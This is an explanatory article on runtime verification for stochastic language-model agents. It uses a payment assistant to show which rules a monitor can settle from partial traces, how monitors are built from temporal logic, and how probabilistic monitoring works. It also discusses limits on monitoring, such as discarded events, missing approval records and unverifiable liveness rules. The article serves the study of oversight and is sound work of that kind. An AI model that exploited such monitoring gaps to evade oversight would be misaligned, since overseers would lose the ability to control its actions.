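# Which Properties of Stochastic AI Agents Can Be Monitored at Runtime

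## What does it mean to monitor a stochastic agent at runtime?

A runtime monitor is a program that reads the record of another system's behaviour while that system is running and reports whether the behaviour meets a stated requirement. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that studies how to build such monitors and which requirements they can check. Researchers developed it for conventional software and now apply it to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses, step by step, which tools to call and with what arguments. Such an agent is stochastic, meaning that two runs from the same starting point can differ by chance.

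In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) describe agents that read mailboxes, move money and edit shared documents, and explain why checking each tool call by itself is not enough. A transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion can be dangerous because nobody approved it. Neither fact is visible in the call, so a monitor has to keep track of earlier events.

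Suppose a small firm connects an assistant to its email account and a payment service. The assistant finds invoices in the mailbox, asks the owner to approve them, pays them, and answers customers' questions.

### Traces and prefixes

An event is one recorded step of a run: a message, a tool call, or the result that a tool returns. The trace of a run is the sequence of its events in order. One run of the assistant might leave this trace:

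request · search · invoice(17) · ask(17) · approve(17) · pay(17) · timeout · status(17) · confirm(17)

The owner asks the assistant to pay whatever is due. The assistant searches the mailbox, finds invoice 17, asks for approval, gets it and pays. The payment service times out, the assistant checks the status, and the service confirms the payment.

A prefix is the part of the trace that exists so far. Just after the payment, the monitor has only the first six events, because the other three have not happened yet and may still turn out differently. Someone who reads the log the next day has all nine. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures while an agent is still working, compares monitoring to a cockpit alarm and reading the log afterwards to an aircraft's black box.

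A trace is a selective record. Kekatos and colleagues' monitors read messages, calls and results, but not the model's internal reasoning. Before checking a rule, they also discard whatever the rule does not need. One recorded run contains a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion and a deletion, which the monitor reduces to an approval followed by a destructive action. What a trace records may also be false. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, distinguishes "a returned record has shown that the contract ended" from "the contract has ended". Likewise, confirm(17) means that the payment service reported a confirmation, whether or not the money was transferred.

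### Why the same prompt gives different runs

The obvious source of randomness is sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one. In an agent, a different token can mean a different tool call, after which the runs diverge. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) illustrates this with two runs of a code-reading agent on identical prompts. Both end in the same answer, but the agent searched and read the files first in one run and made no retrieval calls in the other.

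Operators can switch sampling off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, but a hosted model can still give different outputs for the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from an open model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company attributes the differences mainly to changes in server load from other users. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which can change the result. With code that fixes the order, all 1,000 completions were identical, though in a separate speed test a batch of requests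 took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. It finds the problem worst in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference early on can grow into a different line of thought.

Even with a repeatable model, an agent would not be repeatable, because the tools and people around it also vary. For example, a payment service may respond or time out, and the agent's owner may approve a request, refuse it or not reply.

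Agent and environment together therefore define a probability distribution over traces, the law. It builds up one event at a time:

P(e₁ … eₙ) = P(e₁) · P(e₂ | e₁) · … · P(eₙ | e₁ … eₙ₋₁)

The model determines the factors for calls and messages, and the owner, the customers and the payment service determine the rest. Suppose that when the assistant has an invoice, it asks for approval 97% of the time and otherwise pays immediately, and that the payment service times out on 10% of calls. Then the next two events are an unapproved payment and a timeout in 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.3% of these cases. Nobody knows these numbers for a real assistant, and a monitor usually has to work without them.

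The distribution over an agent's runs depends on every part of what Huang calls a deployment: the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and an environment that includes the users and the mix of tasks. A change to any of these may change the distribution. Huang also separates universal claims, which concern every run the deployment can produce, from statistical claims, which concern the distribution and must specify it.

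### Monitoring, testing and proof

A tester who worries about unapproved payments might invent 500 invoices, run the assistant on them before release and inspect what it did. Monitoring resembles the inspection step. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) likens a monitor to a test oracle, the component that decides whether an observed behaviour fits the specification. But a tester also constructs the inputs, while a monitor works with whatever inputs occur in use. For a stochastic agent, 500 good results are also samples from the distribution produced by the test set-up, and the mix of invoices and owners in real use may produce a different one.

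Model checking is an automated form of proof in which a program takes a mathematical model of a system and establishes whether all of its executions satisfy a given formula. Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that this requires a sufficiently precise model, and contrasts "white-box" systems, which have one, with "black-box" systems, which an observer knows only through their executions. Language-model agents are close to black-box systems. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, calls formal verification before deployment impractical for them because language models are stochastic, opaque and continually updated. Koohestani (2025) adds in *AgentGuard* that a proof that holds before deployment may no longer be valid once the agent operates in the real world.

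*Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) describes monitoring as a lightweight but rigorous method that analyses a single execution trace and complements exhaustive techniques. Monitoring needs no model of the agent and applies to the run in which real money moves, but Koohestani concedes that it proves nothing about the paths the agent did not take.

### Six rules for the assistant

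The firm might want its assistant to obey these rules:

- *Approval*: the assistant makes no payment before the owner has approved that payment.
- *Confirmation*: the payment service eventually confirms every payment.
- *Deadline*: the confirmation arrives within ten steps of the payment.
- *Privacy*: the assistant sends no personal data to an address that the firm has not approved.
- *Isolation*: one customer's data never affects the reply to another customer.
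- *Rate*: at most 1% of the assistant's runs contain a violation.

The rules on approval, confirmation and deadlines concern the order and timing of recognisable events, so temporal logic suits them well. The privacy rule depends on what the text means. The isolation rule compares what the assistant wrote with what it would have written if another customer's data had been different. The rate rule concerns the probability distribution of the assistant's behaviour.

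In this field, a property is the set of traces that meet a requirement, and a formula is a compact way to specify that set. Linear temporal logic, which goes back to Amir Pnueli's work in 1977, adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Its formulas are true or false at a position in a trace. Below, p stands for any one payment, and each formula must hold for every p, starting from the first event.

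The approval rule requires the operator "until", written U. The formula A U B is true if B happens now or at some later position, and A holds at every position before that. We could then write "No payment until approval" as ¬pay(p) U approve(p), but this is slightly too strong because it requires an approval to arrive, and an owner who ignores an invoice breaks no rule. We can fix this with "always", written G. The formula G A is true if A holds now and at every later position.

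**Approval:** (¬pay(p) U approve(p)) ∨ G ¬pay(p)

The payment either happens after its approval or never happens. The letter p ties each approval to a particular payment, and without it, one approval would permit every later payment in the run. Kekatos and colleagues instead write such rules looking backwards, so that whenever an irreversible action occurs, somebody must have approved it earlier. Both forms accept the same traces, and the backward one is easy to program because the monitor only has to record which approvals have occurred.

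The confirmation rule needs "eventually", written F, where F A is true if A holds now or at some later position.

**Confirmation:** G (pay(p) → F confirm(p))

Elkoussy and Perez use the same pattern to require that an agent cite every search it makes. The deadline rule only adds a bound to F:

**Deadline:** G (pay(p) → F≤10 confirm(p))

Bollig defines F≤10 A as "A holds now, or at the next position, or the one after that", and so on up to ten positions ahead. In the trace above, approval comes fifth, payment sixth and confirmation ninth, so the finished run satisfies all three formulas.

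These formulas count steps in events, so ten steps may take a second or a week, and the count depends on which events reach the monitor. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns that discarding events before they reach a monitor can make an old approval look recent. Bollig's notes also treat traces as infinite, a common idealisation for systems that are meant to keep running. Agent runs usually stop, and on a finished trace F requires that the event occurred before the end. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that sits between an agent and its tools, has rules that set obligations the agent must meet before the closing "done" call.

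### Verdicts, false alarms and misses

After each event, the monitor outputs a verdict. In Bollig's notes, as in much of the field, the verdict is "violated" if the run breaks the rule however it continues, "satisfied" if the run meets the rule however it continues, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, state two conditions that most of the literature shares: any acceptance or rejection must be based on a finite prefix of the run, and the monitor may never retract it. They also require soundness, which means that a verdict never contradicts the property.

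Some monitors have only two outputs, alarm and no alarm. Ferrando stresses that "no alarm" does not show that the run satisfies the rule, because it means only that the monitor has not proven a violation.

These definitions describe a monitor that reads every event correctly. Real monitors make mistakes because the log has gaps, a classifier has misjudged what an email contains, or the monitor tries to predict a violation before the prefix proves one. A false alarm is a flag on a compliant run or event, and a miss is a failure to flag a violating one. A monitor can avoid every false alarm by flagging nothing and every miss by flagging everything, so neither rate means much without the other. Huang therefore describes the claim made for a trained warning monitor as a recall (the share of bad runs it catches) at a stated false-alarm rate.

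The false-alarm rate matters most when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a violation, and the monitor flags 90 of those along with 2% of the compliant runs. That makes 198 false alarms and 90 correct ones, so more than two thirds of the owner's interruptions would be unnecessary.

### What "monitorable" can mean

Calling a requirement monitorable can answer three different questions. (AI researchers also use "monitorability" for how much a model's written reasoning reveals; in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), it means whether a monitor can use that reasoning to determine if the model is taking dangerous actions.)

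In runtime verification, "monitorable" usually describes a property, and means that a finite prefix of a run can be enough to settle whether the run meets it. Aceto and colleagues find no generally accepted definition, and give the example "failure never occurs and success eventually does", which is monitorable under one well-known definition but not under several others. The definitions differ in how much they require of a monitor, for instance whether it must catch every violation or only have some chance of reaching a verdict.

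A prefix can also be enough to determine the correct answer for someone with the complete record, but not for a monitor that sees only part of it. Ferrando gives an exact condition for the monitor to see enough: any two prefixes that look the same to it must have the same correct answer. If the assistant's log recorded "owner approved" without identifying the payment, an approved payment and an unapproved one could look identical, and no monitor could then tell them apart. Kekatos and colleagues encountered a simpler form of this problem in AgentDojo, a public collection of agent runs under attack. Its traces contain no approval events, so their approval rules could only react to the type of action.

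The rate rule is a claim about the law, and no single run can settle it, however complete its record. Even many runs leave some uncertainty. If the assistant broke a rule in exactly 1% of its runs, independently each time, it would still have a 13% chance of 200 clean runs in a row. At 2%, the chance would be just under 2%. Observations can make a claim about the law more or less plausible but never certain, so data can settle it only in a statistical sense. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) defines one such sense. A claim is testable if some procedure, checking the data as they arrive, is sure to reject the claim eventually when it is false, while keeping the probability of ever rejecting it when it is true below a chosen limit. The result assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, which for the assistant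 would mean that every run is an independent draw from the same law.

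## Which properties can a finite prefix settle?

Suppose the assistant's log is complete and accurate, and the monitor has no information about how the assistant tends to behave. The only remaining obstacle is that the run has not ended. Runtime verification has an exact theory of which requirements a monitor can judge under these conditions, though most of that theory treats runs as infinite.

### Safety, co-safety and liveness

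If a run begins request · search · invoice(17) · pay(17), nothing that happens afterwards can put an approval before that payment, so every continuation violates the approval rule. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi (2001) call such a prefix bad. A prefix is good if every continuation satisfies the property. Extending a bad prefix always gives another bad prefix, and the same holds for good prefixes, so a monitor never needs to retract a verdict.

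A property is a *safety property* if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. The approval rule is a safety property because any run that breaks it contains an unapproved payment, and the prefix ending with that payment is bad. The privacy rule is also a safety property because the forbidden message is an event in the trace, though recognising it as forbidden is a separate problem.

A *co-safety property* is the counterpart of a safety property. Every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, after which the property holds however the run continues. "The assistant eventually asks the owner about invoice 17" is an example, because nothing that happens after the assistant asks can make it false.

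A *liveness property* is one that every prefix can be extended to satisfy, so it has no bad prefixes. The confirmation rule is a liveness property because outstanding payments may still be confirmed, however many there are.

Leslie Lamport described safety informally as "nothing bad happens" and liveness as "something good eventually happens". In 1985, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined liveness precisely and showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety property is the set of traces with no bad prefix for P, and the liveness property is the set of traces that either satisfy P or have a bad prefix.

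- S is a safety property, because any trace outside it has a bad prefix, and so does every continuation of that prefix.
- L is a liveness property. A prefix that is already bad has all its continuations in L, and any other prefix has a continuation that satisfies P.
- A trace in both sets has no bad prefix and therefore satisfies P. Conversely, every trace that satisfies P is in both.

In the combined requirement "no unapproved payments, and every payment is eventually confirmed", the safety part S is the approval rule. A monitor can catch every violation of S but no violation of the confirmation rule.

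### Two strengths of "monitorable"

In 2006 Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed that it is worth continuing to monitor after a given prefix only if some continuation can still lead to a good or bad prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart build on this idea in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. The most common definition of *monitorable* comes from their work and requires that a verdict still be possible after every prefix. A property is *weakly monitorable* if at least one prefix is good or bad. Aceto and colleagues think the weak version is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks meant.

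Two papers use "strong" monitorability in different senses. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) uses "strongly monitorable" for properties on which a verdict remains possible after every prefix. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) reserves "strong" for properties on which every trace gets a verdict, which is far more demanding. Below, "monitorable" without an adjective has the first meaning.

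*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) uses a robot example to show that a monitor can lose any chance of reaching a verdict on a property that is only weakly monitorable. A rover inspects a nuclear facility, and its rule is that radiation readings stay low until one is high or medium. After a high reading the rover must eventually drive to decontamination, and after a medium one it must keep returning to inspect the tanks forever. If the reading is high, the monitor can output "satisfied" when the rover goes to decontamination. If it is medium, the monitor can never reach a verdict, because any finite number of inspections is compatible with both stopping and carrying on. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix from which no verdict is reachable "ugly". Ferrando and Cardoso's tool detects such a prefix and outputs "give up", so that the operator can use the memory and computing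 power for something else.

For a safety property, a monitor can reach a verdict from any prefix u. If some continuation of u violates the property, that violating trace has a bad prefix, so the monitor can still reach "violated" or has already done so. If no continuation violates it, u is good by definition. Swapping "good" and "bad" gives the proof for co-safety properties.

There are also monitorable properties that are neither, and the combined requirement above is one.

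- It is monitorable, because after any prefix the assistant could make an unapproved payment, which produces a bad prefix.
- It is not a safety property, because an approved payment whose confirmation never arrives violates it without ever producing a bad prefix.
- It is not a co-safety property, because a compliant run always has room for a future violation and so never has a good prefix.

The confirmation rule in this example gets no verdicts by itself, as a proof below shows. Joining it to the approval rule makes the pair "monitorable" but doesn't make a missing confirmation any easier to detect. The label can therefore mislead, and a reader told that a whole policy is monitorable has reason to ask which of its clauses can trigger a verdict.

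Amjad and colleagues prove that joining finitely many monitorable properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives another monitorable property. Joining weakly monitorable properties, however, can give one that is not weakly monitorable. One example is the pair "the assistant searches the mailbox infinitely often, or the second event is a message" and "the assistant searches the mailbox infinitely often, or the second event is not a message". Each is weakly monitorable because the right second event settles it. Joining them with "and" gives "the assistant searches the mailbox infinitely often", which no finite prefix can settle.

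Aceto and colleagues suggest placing these definitions on a spectrum. All of them require soundness, and the more a designer requires beyond that, the fewer properties count as monitorable.

| Guarantee, in addition to soundness | Properties that allow it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Confirmation |
| A verdict on at least one run | Weakly monitorable | The rover's rule |
| A verdict stays possible after every prefix | Monitorable | Approval and confirmation together |
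| Catches every violation | Safety | Approval |
| Catches every satisfaction | Co-safety | "Eventually asks about invoice 17" |
| A verdict on every run | Both safety and co-safety | "The first event is a request" |

The final row assumes that runs never end. If a run may also stop at any moment without notice, Aceto and colleagues show that a monitor can reach a verdict on every run only for trivial properties (those that all traces satisfy, or none). The monitor would have to give a verdict on the run that stops before its first event, and since verdicts are irrevocable, that verdict would apply to every other run.

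The guarantee a monitor should provide depends on its job. Aceto and colleagues advise that a monitor which protects one software module from another's bad output should catch every violation, while a weaker guarantee may be enough for a best-effort monitor that works alongside other checks. A monitor on a payment tool is of the first kind, so it should catch every violation. Havelund and Peled (2023), in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification*, note that practitioners commonly concentrate on safety properties because a violation of one always shows in finite time.

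### From a formula to a monitor

A program can construct the monitor from a formula in temporal logic. Ferrando and Cardoso describe Bauer and colleagues' method for this in six steps. The example below applies them to the approval rule for one payment, where the only kinds of event are approve, pay and other.

1. Write down the formula and its negation. The negation of the approval rule is "a payment occurs with no approval before it".
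2. Translate each formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite graph that reads an endless trace event by event and accepts it if the path passes through marked states infinitely often. Both automata can use the same three states here. The run starts in *waiting*, "approve" leads from there to *approved*, and "pay" leads from *waiting* to *broken*. Other events change nothing, and there is no way out of *approved* or *broken*. For the rule, the marked states are *waiting* and *approved*. For the negation, only *broken* is marked.
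3. For each state, check whether the automaton accepts any trace at all from there. The rule's automaton does so from *waiting* and *approved*, and the negation's does so from *waiting* and *broken*.
4. Turn both into ordinary automata for finite traces, whose accepting states are the ones that passed step 3. One now accepts the prefixes that can still turn out compliant, and the other accepts those that can still turn out violating.
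5. Make both automata deterministic, so that every prefix leads to exactly one state. In this example they already are.
6. Run the two side by side. If the rule's automaton rejects the prefix, output "violated". If the negation's automaton rejects it, output "satisfied". If both accept, output "inconclusive".

The result is a machine with three states:

| State | After "approve" | After "pay" | After any other event | Verdict |
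|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Broken | Waiting | Inconclusive |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved | Satisfied |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Violated |

On the example run, this machine outputs "inconclusive" for the first four events and "satisfied" at the fifth, approve(17). The payment, which is the sixth event, does not change the verdict.

Bauer and colleagues insist on three verdicts because a monitor with only "alarm" and "no alarm" would report "no alarm" for both *waiting* and *approved*. They also prove that the method gives the smallest deterministic monitor for the formula, and that this monitor reaches each verdict at the earliest possible event.

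A monitor for the whole rule needs one copy of the machine for each payment, and outputs "violated" as soon as any copy does. It never outputs "satisfied", because another invoice could always arrive and the assistant might pay it without asking.

In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This seems to matter little in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors from a well-known collection of specifications by Matthew Dwyer and others, and almost all of them had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

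A monitor can also rewrite the formula after every event instead of using an automaton. A search leaves the approval formula for payment 17 unchanged, approve(17) turns it into "true", and pay(17) without prior approval turns it into "false". Amjad and colleagues prove that this yields the same verdicts as an automaton, provided that the program recognises every formula that is always true or always false. A simplifier that uses little computation may miss some of these formulas. For example, "the next event is a payment, or the next event is not a payment" is true from the start, but a simplifier that processes each half separately only reduces it to "true" after the next event.

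### Why "eventually" gets no verdict and a deadline does

Let u be any prefix of a run of the assistant. If u is followed by a confirmation for every outstanding payment and then only mailbox searches, the run satisfies the confirmation rule. If u is instead followed by a payment for a new invoice and then only searches, the run violates the rule. So u is neither a good nor a bad prefix. Since this holds for every prefix, the monitor outputs "inconclusive" forever, and the rule is not even weakly monitorable. Amjad and colleagues give essentially this proof for "every request is eventually acknowledged".

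The proof assumes that a new invoice can always arrive. For payment 17 alone, if the assistant can make that payment only once, the arrival of confirm(17) settles whether the property holds. Ferrando and Cardoso note more generally that knowledge about the system can change which properties are monitorable. But even for a single payment, no prefix can prove that the confirmation will never come, which is the case the firm cares about.

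The deadline rule, by contrast, is a safety property. If a run violates it, some payment at position i has no confirmation at any position from i to i + 10. The prefix ending at position i + 10 is then bad, because later events cannot change those positions. In the example run, the payment is the sixth event, so if no confirmation had arrived by event 16, the monitor would output "violated" at that event.

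The standard way to fix an open-ended requirement is to add a deadline, but this changes the requirement. A confirmation at event 17 would break the deadline rule and satisfy the original one. No fixed deadline is equivalent to the original rule. If the first payment takes one step to confirm, the second takes two, the third takes three and so on, every payment is confirmed, but the run eventually breaks any fixed deadline. The firm has to choose the deadline, and a short one makes the monitor flag payments that are merely slow, while a long one delays reports of failed payments.

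A deadline counted in events may also never expire. If the payment service hangs and the assistant silently waits for it, the tenth event never happens. A monitor with a clock avoids this, so a deadline in minutes is better for an agent that can stall. Grosen and colleagues give the example "a occurs within 10 time units, and b does not occur within 20". After an a at time 3 and a c at time 7, the verdict is inconclusive. At time 22 it is "satisfied", although nothing more has happened.

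Requirements like the confirmation rule are common. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) reports that Bauer and colleagues took 97 formulas from the specification collection and found 43 (44%) for which the monitor stays inconclusive on every prefix. The formulas are meant to represent what engineers want to specify.

A monitor can still report something useful about such rules if it is allowed to change its verdicts. Bauer and colleagues proposed a variant that replaces "inconclusive" with "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated", depending on whether the rule would hold if the run stopped now. For the confirmation rule, the output would change to "presumably violated" at pay(17) and back to "presumably satisfied" at confirm(17). These verdicts in effect track open items and guarantee nothing about how the run will turn out. Fischer instead attaches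 a statistical confidence to each prediction, which requires assumptions about the system's randomness.

### Properties as shapes in a space of traces

The same theory has a geometric form. The distance between two different traces is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of events they share before they first differ. Two runs that agree on exactly their first ten events are about 0.001 apart. All the continuations of one prefix form a ball in this space, and a longer prefix gives a smaller ball.

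Co-safety properties are the open sets, because each trace in the set has a good prefix and so a ball around it lies inside the set. Safety properties are the closed sets, which contain all their limits. The confirmation rule is not closed, so it is not a safety property. Runs in which a payment is confirmed after 10 events, 100, 1,000 and so on all satisfy the rule, but they get closer and closer to a run in which the payment is never confirmed, and that run violates the rule. Liveness properties are the dense sets, which means that every ball contains a trace that satisfies the property.

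The traces on which the monitor never reaches a verdict form the boundary of the property. A property is monitorable exactly when no ball lies entirely inside its boundary. Equivalently, the traces that get a verdict are dense, meaning every prefix can be extended to one of them. Volker Diekert and Martin Leucker first established this characterisation. Amjad and colleagues derived it independently and verified their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

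For the approval rule, the boundary is the set of all compliant runs. A monitor never reaches a verdict on these runs, but at any point a single unapproved payment would produce the verdict "violated", which is enough to make the rule monitorable.

### Deciding monitorability by algorithm

A property is monitorable if every inconclusive state in its three-valued machine has a path to "satisfied" or "violated". Once the machine is built, an ordinary graph search can check this. Starting from a Büchi automaton for the property, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is still feasible for the short formulas that people usually write.

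Monitorability is harder to decide when a property involves clocks. Grosen and colleagues studied properties specified by timed automata, which have clocks that they can reset and compare with constants. An algorithm can decide whether such a property is monitorable if the automaton is deterministic, but no algorithm can do so for every nondeterministic automaton. They prove the second result by turning any timed automaton into a property that is monitorable if and only if the original automaton accepts every finite input, a question already known to be undecidable.

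For deterministic timed automata, their method can also compute how soon a verdict could arrive. If the rule is "b occurs between time 20 and time 40" and b has not occurred by time 5.1, a "satisfied" verdict is at least 14.9 time units away and a "violated" verdict at least 34.9. An operator can use these figures to decide when to query the monitor next.

All of this assumes that the property is given as a formula or an automaton. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Rosu, 2012) shows that there are as many safety properties as real numbers, that no formalism can express them all, and that monitoring one can be arbitrarily hard. There may be a bad prefix that no practical program can recognise. The approval rule is easy to monitor because its automaton needs only three states. The privacy rule is also a safety property, but nobody has an automaton for "contains personal data".

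### When the run ends

Aceto and colleagues observe that if the log marks the end of a run, every property becomes monitorable, even the confirmation rule, because the monitor eventually receives the whole run and can then give a verdict.

Suppose the log stops three events after a payment, before any confirmation. If the run is over, it has broken the deadline rule, but the same prefix could belong to a run that is about to continue with a confirmation. Without an explicit end event, or a timeout that counts as one, the monitor cannot distinguish these cases, and the deadline rule is no longer a safety property.

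Marking the end of a run makes the distinction between monitorable and unmonitorable rules much less important for agents. The more important questions are when the monitor reaches a verdict and how much damage the agent can do before then.

| Rule | Earliest "violated" | Earliest "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | At the unapproved payment | End of run |
| Privacy | When the message goes out | End of run |
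| Deadline | Ten events after the payment, or the end of the run if that is sooner | End of run |
| Confirmation | End of run | End of run |

Safety rules are the best suited to monitoring on a finite prefix, but the monitor flags an unapproved payment only as the money leaves the account. To act sooner, it must check the proposed call before the tool executes it, which makes the monitor a gate. For the confirmation rule, the delay depends on what the firm counts as a run. If a run is one invoice, the verdict may come within minutes. If the assistant works continuously and the log closes once a month, a failed payment may go unnoticed for weeks. Very short runs cause false alarms. If the log closes in the evening and the bank confirms the next morning, the monitor will already have reported a violation.

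The right-hand column shows that, while the assistant is still working, the monitor cannot certify that it is complying with any of these rules. After ten thousand properly approved payments, the verdict on the approval rule is still "inconclusive", as it was after the first event.

A property can be monitorable even when a verdict is unlikely, because the definition requires only that some continuation would settle the question, and the assistant may never produce that continuation. If, as before, the assistant skips the approval step for 3% of invoices, independently each time, the monitor has a 46% chance of outputting "violated" during a run with 20 invoices. If the assistant never skips the step, that chance is zero, but the approval rule is just as monitorable.

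## What changes when the agent's behaviour is random?

A prefix is good or bad only if every possible continuation leads to the same verdict, including continuations that almost never happen, such as a confirmation after a very long silence. If the probability of each continuation is known, a monitor can give a verdict without being certain, and most of the limits on monitoring unending runs disappear. These limits still apply if the probabilities are unknown or if the log omits part of the agent's state.

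### When the law is known

Suppose the monitor knows the law of the assistant's traces and sees every event. After n events, it can compute the conditional probability that the whole run satisfies a property φ:

Mₙ = P(φ | e₁ … eₙ)

By Lévy's zero-one law, Mₙ converges with probability 1, to 1 if the run satisfies φ and to 0 if it violates φ. The only condition is that φ is measurable, meaning that the probability law over runs assigns it a probability. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues prove this in *On Probabilistic Monitorability* for every formula of the linear-time μ-calculus, which can express everything that linear temporal logic can.

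The monitor can turn Mₙ into a verdict by choosing the more probable answer. Given the events so far, the verdict is wrong with probability Mₙ or 1 − Mₙ, whichever is smaller. Averaged over all runs, this probability tends to 0 as n grows. The share of runs with a wrong verdict therefore stays below any chosen level, such as 0.1%, once the prefix is long enough.

Take payment 17, and suppose the payment service loses 2% of payments without reporting it. For the rest, each event after the payment has a 50% chance of being the confirmation. The monitor can then compute how likely a late confirmation is:

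| Events since the payment, none a confirmation | Probability that a confirmation will come |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 4.6% |
| 20 | 0.005% |

None of these prefixes is bad, but after 20 events without a confirmation, one is unlikely to come. A monitor that reports a lost payment after ten events without a confirmation catches every lost payment and wrongly reports about 0.1% of the others. The deadline here tests the original confirmation rule, with an error rate that follows from the known probability law, whereas without a known law, adding a deadline replaced the rule with a different one. If the service slows down so that each event has only a 10% chance of being the confirmation, the same monitor wrongly reports 35% of good payments.

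The result for a whole run can be less useful. If the assistant keeps paying invoices forever and each payment has an independent 2% chance of getting lost, almost every run contains a lost payment. Mₙ is therefore 0 before the first event, so the monitor can output "violated" without reading any events. The verdict is correct, but it doesn't help the owner find a lost payment. Questions about one payment, or about the next 20, are more informative.

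### When nobody knows the law

Aceto and colleagues ask what a monitor can guarantee whatever the system's probabilities are. They model the system as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A monitor is probabilistically sound if, for every such chain, the probability that it reports "satisfied" is at most the probability that the property holds, and the probability that it reports "violated" is at most the probability that the property fails. It is probabilistically complete if, for every chain, each verdict is at least as probable as the corresponding outcome.

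They prove that these definitions are equivalent to the ordinary ones without probabilities. If a monitor gives a wrong verdict on even one trace, some chain produces that trace with probability 1. The monitor is always wrong on that chain, so allowing a margin of error does not help. The ten-event monitor fails this way if the payment service always confirms at the eleventh event.

Knowledge about the agent's randomness helps the monitor, but the randomness itself does not. Aceto and colleagues conclude that a monitor can handle more properties only if it makes random choices itself or has some information about the system.

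### When the law is known but the state is hidden

A hidden Markov chain is a Markov chain whose states an observer cannot see. Each state produces an output, and several states can produce the same one. In 2011, Prasad Sistla, Miloš Žefran and Yao Feng defined monitorability for such systems in terms of error probabilities. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2016) restates the definition for chains with finitely many states.

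With probability 1, a run of a finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and then visits each of them infinitely often. If the chain also tracks the state of an automaton for the formula, the group determines whether the run is good (satisfies the formula) or bad (violates it). The system is monitorable if, for every ε > 0, there is a monitor that raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − ε on bad runs and at most ε on good ones. Monitorability therefore depends on both the system and the property, whereas under the classical definition it depends only on the property.

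If the monitor could see the states, Lévy's law would guarantee that the probability of any formula being true converges to 0 or 1 as the monitor watches. Hidden states can prevent this. Suppose 10% of transfers fail silently. The service answers "accepted" for 80% of the successful transfers and 40% of the failed ones, and "pending" for the rest. Later log entries don't depend on whether the transfer succeeded. The probability of failure is then about 5% after "accepted" and 25% after "pending", and it stays there however long the monitor watches.

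To decide whether a system is monitorable, Kiefer and Sistla split it into two hidden chains, one that behaves like its bad runs and one like its good runs. The system is monitorable exactly when the total variation distance between the two chains is 1. This distance is the largest difference between the two chains' probabilities for the same set of outputs, so a distance of 1 means that some set has probability 1 under one chain and 0 under the other. An algorithm can check this in polynomial time by solving a series of linear programs. Kiefer and Sistla also correct the 2011 paper's claim that the problem is undecidable.

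When the distance is 1, their monitors compare how probable the outputs are under each chain, and the error falls exponentially with the number of outputs. The monitors can still need many outputs. In one of their examples, one chain produces the output "a" with probability ½ + δ and the other with probability ½ − δ. The number of outputs needed for a given error grows as 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples it.

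All of this requires the exact transition probabilities, which nobody has for a language-model agent.

### Restarting suspect runs

*Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) presents a monitor that is not given the chain's probabilities or its number of states. The chain must be finite, and the monitor must be able to observe its states and detect when one repeats. The monitor can abort a run and restart the system. It must ensure that, with probability 1, it restarts only finitely often and the final run satisfies the monitored formula. This is possible only if the formula has a positive probability of holding.

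For a safety property, the monitor aborts a run whenever it sees a violation. For "eventually", it can abort the first run after one step, the second after two, and so on until a run succeeds. For other formulas, the monitor needs a way to spot a run that is probably going wrong. Once a run revisits a state, the monitor has a *candidate*, the set of states among which the run now seems to be circulating. A candidate is bad if circulating there forever would violate the formula.

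The cautious version of the monitor aborts as soon as the candidate is bad. Esparza and colleagues prove that it achieves the task, but it can be very wasteful. If the assistant is in the state "waiting for confirmation" twice in a row, that state alone is a bad candidate, and the monitor aborts a run that may have succeeded with a little more time. In one family of chains, a run must pass through n states, with a 50% chance of pausing at each. The cautious monitor aborts at every pause, so only about one run in 2ⁿ gets through.

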